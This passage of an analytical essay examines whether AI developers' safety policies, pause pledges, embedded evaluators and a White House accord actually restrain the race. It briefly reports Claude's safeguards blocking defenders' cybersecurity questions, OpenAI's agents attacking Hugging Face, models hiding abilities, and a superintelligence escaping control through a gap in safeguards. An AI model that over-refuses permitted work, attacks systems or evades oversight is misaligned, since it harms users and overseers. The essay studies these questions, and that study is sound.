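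The clearest sign of commercial pressure concerns recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to achieve it, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei's public essays name recursive self-improvement as one of his main reasons for alarm. His position is consistent, because he believes a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. But a careless company could give investors the same explanation, so his belief is weak evidence that Anthropic would behave differently.

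Dave Karpf, who studies what technology executives write, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

The listing is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. Someone who sincerely believed the "better us than them" argument would sell shares to pay for computing power, and so would someone who only wanted to get rich. What a company gives up when safety and revenue conflict is more informative. By that test, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview to selected defenders counts in its favour, as do its employees' refusals of enormous offers, although many of those employees owned shares that were rising fast.

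OpenAI's leaders make a similar promise. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling if it was not confident enough about safety. OpenAI had already interrupted some training, but only after the attack on Hugging Face had done harm.

Even a company that always kept such promises would control only its own models. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, and that its own approach might not fully reduce the resulting risks.

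## Setting an example that rivals copy

A careful laboratory may influence rivals it cannot control. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one developer's good safety practices push the others to match them and so counteract the race to the bottom.

A company in a race to the top needs its rivals to become safer, whereas a team that plans to build first needs them to lose. The company therefore gives its safety methods away, and it can succeed even if a rival using them finishes first. In November 2026 Amodei described how this is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes technical safety methods, and other companies adopt them. Researchers who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, and customers and journalists sometimes add similar pressure. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because many people produce it without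 a plan, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), he had told a critic weeks earlier that it works only for a company at the frontier. Anthropic's influence on its rivals therefore has to outweigh the harm the company does by keeping up with them.

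### Recruits, customers and the press

Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own experience. When candidates join because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. Almost every time, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Outsiders cannot check this because he names no practice or company, but it is plausible. Companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, some of whom care about safety. Coxon, for instance, joined Anthropic because of its reputation.

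Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects it can mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their choice, and the rival then overestimates how much it matters to recruits. The practice would still spread, but a company that copies it only to attract recruits could drop it when they stop asking about it.

Recruits can also influence a rival only as much as it values hiring them. Suppose five researchers a year turn down a company because it lacks some safety practice, and replacing each one costs $5 million. The company gains by adopting the practice if it costs less than $25 million a year. That would pay for a safety team or a detailed public report on each model, but not for holding back a leading model for several months. At its autumn 2026 rate of sales, Anthropic would lose about $2 billion if its revenue fell by a tenth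 for four months.

Customers do not always reward caution. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says rivals sometimes use this to win sales from the company. Those rivals have a commercial reason not to copy the safeguards. However, Anthropic's app topped Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands over the use of its models, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which drew on Axios. Some consumers evidently reward a public stand, but the downloads do not show that any rival changed its behaviour.

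Publicity has at least made Anthropic explain itself. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that the company was not answering the main criticism of its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer, and conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better. One decision was to keep its Mythos models from general release between February and June, which he thinks gave up much of a lead of several months. Zhipu did not follow that example with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download.

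### How safety policies spread

The best-documented case of copying concerns frontier safety policies, in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Most contain if-then commitments, promises to take set precautions, or to stop, if a system reaches a stated level of capability. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first company to try it. The dates of the first two policies below come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

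| Date | Event | Policies in total |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 3 |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish policies | 3 |
| By March 2025 | Nine more companies have published | 12 |
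| December 2025 | METR counts again | 12 |

In a post on its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) counted it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its original policy, although Google DeepMind took eight months. Williams and Freund agree in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's.

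However, companies that publish similar policies one after another may be responding to the same thing instead of to each other. OpenAI could have taken the idea from METR directly. The Seoul commitments are an even more obvious explanation for the later policies, because signatories had to publish by 10 February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Seven of Anthropic's eleven followers published around that deadline, and all twelve companies that METR lists as having policies had signed the commitments. This does not prove that the summit caused the policies, since companies willing to publish may also have been the ones willing to sign. The most likely explanation is that the companies followed Anthropic's model and published in time for the summit's deadline.

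The example and the promise did not lead every company to publish a safety policy. Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the twenty as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are on neither the list of signers nor the list of publishers.

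Governments have since turned part of the example into law. According to Williams and Freund, the companies' policies were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

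The best argument for leading by example is that it can help turn a practice into law. A company that already follows a practice makes it hard for others to tell lawmakers that the practice is impossible, and a law reaches developers that would never adopt the practice voluntarily. But companies may treat a legal duty as paperwork. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. The laws also make later copying poor evidence of Anthropic's influence, since a company that publishes a framework may simply be obeying SB 53.

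### What the copies kept

METR compared the contents of the twelve policies in December 2025.

| Element | Companies that include it | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds of dangerous capability | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
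| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Counting policies overstates how far Anthropic's example spread, because the elements that every policy shares can require little of a company. Any company that sells a model wants some safeguards on it, and a promise to update a policy requires almost nothing. A promise to stop work can require a major sacrifice, and a third of the companies made no such promise about development. Cohere's policy lacks five of the nine elements and concentrates on harms such as malware and unlawful discrimination.

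The research organisation SaferAI graded the same twelve companies' policies more strictly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The grades cover written policies, which may differ from what staff do, and the researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement.

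Some of Anthropic's most distinctive arrangements hardly spread to other companies. It has an executive in charge of its safety policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receives the reports behind decisions to release models. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having such an executive, and ten scored zero for having an oversight body outside the board. Both arrangements let someone challenge the managers who would have to introduce them. Anthropic has not copied every good idea either. It scored 10% for having a standing committee that advises its leaders on safety, while OpenAI scored 90%.

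### Classifiers and embedded evaluators

The classifier is Anthropic's clearest example of a technical method that rivals adopted. It is a separate program that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks dangerous material. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company built its classifiers to meet that requirement and switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons, but does not name them.

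Those companies may have had their own reasons. METR's comparison quotes OpenAI's finding that an early version of its deep research tool, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. A company that gets such a result needs a filter whatever Anthropic does. Anthropic's work could still have helped by showing that classifiers were practical at a reasonable cost, which Anthropic itself had not known when it made the promise. Most technical methods probably spread this way: one developer pays for the experiments, and others with the same problem use the result.

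In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access. This is the best example of direct copying, because Altman explicitly accepted his proposal. Other rivals were less specific. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Musk repeated his own proposal that competitors review each other's models before release, and that Hassabis linked Amodei's essay to his plan for an industry standards body. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Musk's reply, "Dario is right", did not name a policy.

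Even here, other causes contributed. Altman said pacing had already been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI, which had let outside investigators study the Hugging Face attack before Amodei made his proposal. Amodei reports that a later White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. By December, Mowshowitz thought companies were falling short of the promise. In his view, they were admitting evaluators but not giving them full access, both to protect trade secrets and because they found the arrangement expensive and annoying. If he is right, OpenAI copied an admirable commitment and then ran into the same difficulties as Anthropic.

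### Copying a retreat

Rivals can also copy one another in weakening their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI committed in February 2025 to letting outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that commitment and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "may notify". Google DeepMind removed numbers from some of its definitions of dangerous capability and replaced the names of three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained why. Companies may improve their internal practice while simplifying what they publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

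OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is harder to judge. OpenAI promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, and stopped testing specifically for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). An outside reader wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was clearer and much better on the risks of using misaligned models inside the company, but not much of a commitment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

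Several companies have exceptions of this kind. Anthropic's original policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its exception six months later, and by the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's policy also let it consider rivals' risks when deciding on a release. Stelling and colleagues warn that, under such clauses, one company lowering its standards lowers the baseline for the others. If Anthropic deserves credit for the spread of safety policies because it went first, it also deserves some of the blame for these exceptions. The evidence for its influence is equally circumstantial in both cases.

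In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, it explained its reasons at length. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. They welcome another new clause, in which Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and costs about the same. The clause does not cover safeguards that cost much more.

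### How high the top is

Mowshowitz's main objection would stand even if rivals copied Anthropic faithfully. He thinks what Anthropic treats as the top safety standard is "still woefully inadequate". On his account, Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and so draws rivals into competing on both. Rivals who match its precautions would then reach the most dangerous systems sooner, with protection that is still too weak.

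Stelling and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of how far copying would fall short. If every company copied Anthropic's policy, each would score 34%. If every company instead adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion, each would score 54%. The best practices for analysing and evaluating risk would earn only 39%. Measures against losing control of an AI are the weakest of the safeguards, with a median score of 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do. Companies could raise the 54% and 39% limits by inventing better practices, but not by copying alone.

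The value of a rise to 54% depends on how much partial precautions reduce risk. Suppose five projects each have a 10% risk of catastrophe and start at the median score of 18%. If a project's risk shrinks in proportion to its distance from a perfect score, the rise cuts each risk to about 5.6% and the chance of at least one catastrophe from 41% to about 25%. If precautions achieve nothing until they are nearly complete, the chance stays at 41%.

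Amodei's argument relies on something like the gradual case. He writes that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei gives little argument for this. Each may be right about a different danger. Better safeguards against misuse stop some attacks even if they miss others, and Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But a superintelligence trying to escape control might need only one gap in the safeguards, so halving the number of gaps might not help much.

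A defender of Anthropic can also argue that the company should be compared with a world in which it did not exist, where rivals would still race and might have weaker policies. The more Anthropic has sped up its rivals, the weaker this defence is.

### Whether an industry can restrain itself

Karpf objects to companies setting their own standards. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if they earned far less than the Anthropic staff beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned as much, the money would come from people with a large stake in the company. He expected something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting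 firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on labelling AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

Outsiders invited by a company can still publish embarrassing findings, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. But they had access because OpenAI allowed it. A supervisor with legal powers could also have insisted on examining how the company had handled the earlier warning signs.

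Amodei accepts much of Karpf's conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants a law requiring embedded evaluators. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start towards such rules. Karpf had already objected that the rules Amodei favours would help Anthropic against its competitors by requiring everyone to do what it already does. That is a reason to examine Anthropic's proposals carefully, but any rule based on a practice that works will favour the company that adopted it first. The larger danger is that lawmakers will require only what the leading company finds convenient.

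Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the delay in making such rules. According to Atlas Daily, he told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic can point to its part in SB 53, which Amodei included among his nine decisions. Yet that law still leaves much to the companies, because a developer that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as one.

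## Promising to hold back, alone or together

Promising to slow down or stop is a bigger commitment than setting an example, which a company can do while still building at full speed. Developers have made three kinds of promise. The first is to stop at a certain level of danger whatever rivals do. This needs nobody's agreement, but the company may lose its place in the race. The second is to stop if rivals stop too, which doesn't hold the company back until they do. The third is to give up its own project and help a careful rival finish first. This takes the most trust, because the company has to accept that a competitor should be the one to build AGI.

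### OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

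Keeping this promise could do more good than just stopping. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of the next developer. If OpenAI stops, the leader's advantage grows from one month to six. If OpenAI also lends its researchers and computers, that advantage may grow further, and the leader can spend all of that time on safety.

But the trigger is hard to apply. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close to success. When the leading companies are level, a rival with an even chance of building AGI within two years has no clear advantage, because OpenAI's own chance is about the same. Each company could wait for the other to give way. The clause is easiest to apply when a careful rival is far ahead, but by then OpenAI would have little chance of winning anyway.

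The clause has had no visible effect on OpenAI's recent conduct. Even after its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, the company kept competing with Anthropic, the developer with the best safety grades. On 30 November Brockman and Altman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards. They wanted a market in which many companies succeed, and did not mention the 2018 promise. OpenAI could reply that no rival is clearly ahead, so the charter's condition has not been met.

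### Promises to stop at a threshold

The early if-then commitments came closest to a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described Anthropic's original policy this way, saying the company would stop building its tools if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since changed their wording on rivals that go ahead without safeguards.

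| Developer | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind. Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. | February 2026: pause if Anthropic is leading the race and judges the danger to be material. |
| OpenAI | December 2023: do not develop a model further if its risk is still critical after safeguards. No exception for rivals. | April 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. |
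| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold back development or release, or add further checks, if a model nears a dangerous capability before safeguards are ready. | February 2025: adopting the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |

OpenAI's exception has the most conditions, and it would not by itself lead companies to keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another. If two companies each promised to stay more protective than the other, neither could lower its safeguards first. But a third developer with no safeguards would free both to lower theirs to just above its level.

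*The pause Anthropic deleted* gives the company's reason for its 2026 change, which is that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic decides for itself whether it is the front-runner and whether the danger is material. A pause that depends on being in front can last only as long as the lead does. The best models of late 2026 score almost the same, so whether Anthropic counts as the leader may depend on which index it consults.

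Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended revisions of this kind before they happened. He compared if-then commitments, which companies could publish while still vague and then improve, to early versions of a product. He argued that mature risk management, as in nuclear power, could take decades to develop, and that AI was moving too fast to wait for it. He advised critics to complain less about a lack of rigour and to watch how often companies revised their policies and whether they answered the questions they had left open.

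This is a good defence of changing a test or threshold after learning more about it. It is a weaker defence of changing the promise to stop, which is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic's founders already knew in 2023 that they had competitors, so the company's concerns about rivals in 2026 were not a new discovery.

### Whether stopping alone achieves anything

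In June 2026, Anthropic set out the case against one company pausing alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its argument that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. It could also let the least cautious developers catch up.

A leading developer that pauses delays the next level of capability by at most the length of its lead. If it is one month ahead and pauses for six, its rival reaches that level one month later than the leader would have, then leads for the other five. A pause by the company in second place does not delay the frontier unless the leader was hurrying because of it.

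Stopping also removes only the company's own risk. Suppose there are five projects. Four each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the fifth, a careful one, has a 1% chance. The total risk is 35.0%. If the careful project closes, the total falls only to 34.4%. The more careful a company is, the less it achieves directly by stopping, and the world loses whatever safety methods it would have shared.

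All of this assumes that rivals carry on exactly as before, which is doubtful. People in the laboratory race tended to copy their rivals' last move. OpenAI reportedly hurried to release ChatGPT because of a rumour about Claude, and if a competitor's progress speeds a company up, the competitor's absence should slow it down. In the example, if the pressure eases enough to lower each remaining project's risk from 10% to 9%, the total falls to 31.4%. If the careful company's departure instead weakens the others' safety work and raises their risk to 11%, the total rises to 37.3%. Either change is far larger than the direct effect of stopping.

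Felstead adds an objection, similar to Tan's "saviour premium", that each laboratory may believe it is the most careful and so conclude that it should continue. People who reason this way also tend to be very sure that somebody else would take their place. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and if one left, the rest might become less frantic and investors less willing to fund the race.

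The historical record is short. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race. He thought the decision "had real commercial consequences", but the race started anyway. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead attributes this to the companies' uncertainty about whether the others would follow. Neither case tested what would happen if a company at the very front publicly stopped and invited the others to join it.

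### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic made that invitation in *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June 2026, which described how much of the work of building AI its models had taken over. According to a summary from Fudan University, Claude was writing over 80% of the company's new code by May, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in the same period of 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

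The company then said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under its demanding conditions, several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to agree to stop in the same circumstances, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

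A promise like this addresses the worry about losing ground, since nobody has to stop first. But it becomes less likely to take effect with each company that must agree. If four rivals each have an 80% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software developer on the blog Tech Trenches, called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

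The statement still changed what the company could be asked to do. In July its leaders signed the AI workers' petition for tools to slow development, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. By the start of September both companies had paused some training after incidents involving their agents and had asked METR to review what went wrong. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the petition. A commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

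### The September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk agreed an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

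Amodei saw little value in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The models could not yet act, deceive or attack computers in any coherent way, so he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways that researchers could examine, so he thought extra time had become useful. He wanted companies to use it for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and longer testing.

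The Anthropic co-founder's plan starts with embedded evaluators at each company. Next, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments help where the law gets in the way. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he preferred a law, but laws take time, so he wanted companies to start setting standards themselves. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

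None of the executives who agreed with him on 12 September named a speed or a date. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that the essay was "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have the rules written in their favour. Sacks ignored Amodei's reason for wanting coordination, but it is fair to judge a company that says it must slow down by whether it does so.

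### The antitrust suit

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's renamed xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also point to the July petition as an early sign of coordination.

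The plaintiffs object to private companies agreeing among themselves, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to requests for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if self-serving agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. Amodei had foreseen part of the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

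Whether a joint pause is legal depends on the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, without considering any justification. One of these is an agreement between competitors to limit output. Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a joint pause has this form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

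He illustrates the difficulty with a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety standards. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that anyone will stop.
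- If the companies sign a contract to stop together, a court may condemn it outright.
- If each company separately hires the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

The features that make a pause believable, such as notification, inspection and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages against what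 the pause might achieve.

The authorities also offer little guidance. They have withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and official advice on a particular plan can take months, according to Just Security. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, shared information and pooled resources among the milder forms of cooperation that this uncertainty may discourage. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival would involve all three.

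The suit looks weaker than the general legal problem. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay on the same day is weak evidence of one. Google's later releases weaken it further, since *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But the case continues. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that SpaceXAI was trying to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part into private arbitration. On 16 November the judge refused to separate it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

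### The charge of a cartel

Some critics make the same accusation in political terms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* gives the fullest version. It argues that AI companies lose money because each has to keep spending on training to stay level with the others. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without fear that a competitor would overtake it. The article adds that new rules would burden start-ups most, and that cooperation with China might remove the cheap Chinese models that undercut American ones.

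The magazine compares the plan to two episodes in American history. During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices up, and his proposal influenced the National Recovery Administration. Earlier, railway companies lobbied for published rates, which stopped members of their cartels from secretly cutting prices. On this view, embedded evaluators would similarly stop AI companies from secretly breaking their commitments.

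The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. This is the more serious conflict of interest, because the sum is large and comes from the company under inspection.

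The charge describes a real incentive, and the railway comparison is apt because an inspector who can prove that nobody is training a forbidden model could in principle police other kinds of agreement too. However, a safety pact does not require companies to share prices or customer lists, and a court or regulator could forbid them to. Leaving the companies to compete, as The American Conservative proposes, would also preserve the original problem, which is that competition pushes them to cut precautions. Felstead wants a narrow legal mechanism with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion. ProMarket had already suggested, as a safeguard, that an earlier group of companies cooperating on cyber defence submit its plan to the Justice Department in advance.

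So far the companies have not behaved like a successful cartel. They have kept releasing models and have asked for laws and outside inspectors, which cartels usually avoid. But that may be due as much to a failure to agree on anything as to good intentions.

The magazine also argues that rules that slow or restrict models can leave defenders with worse tools. Hugging Face's staff could not use Claude to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents because Claude's safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. They used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

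### The White House accord

President Trump had called the campaign for limits on AI a "conspiracy". He wondered why the companies wanted rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Business Standard's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made illegal AI deal* (2026). On 29 September he nevertheless unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six industry leaders signed it: Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

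Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody repairs what it finds.
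3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

No layer of the accord limits how fast a company may build, so the signatories have promised to look carefully but not to hold back. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. Because the accord is voluntary, it leaves antitrust law unchanged and did not give Amodei the waiver he had asked for.

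The accord's main value for pacing is that it commits Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which had promised little of the kind before, to admit an outside evaluator in some form. A company that wanted to prove to its rivals that it had stopped would need an evaluator they trusted.

### 30 November: a delay, a wait and a reply

Anthropic did act alone, according to Amodei's second essay. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no incident had forced the delay and that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security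 problems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow.

As an experiment, the company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend it. The wait is part of a larger legislative proposal that would also let the government block training or release.

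Altman and Brockman published their own statement a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

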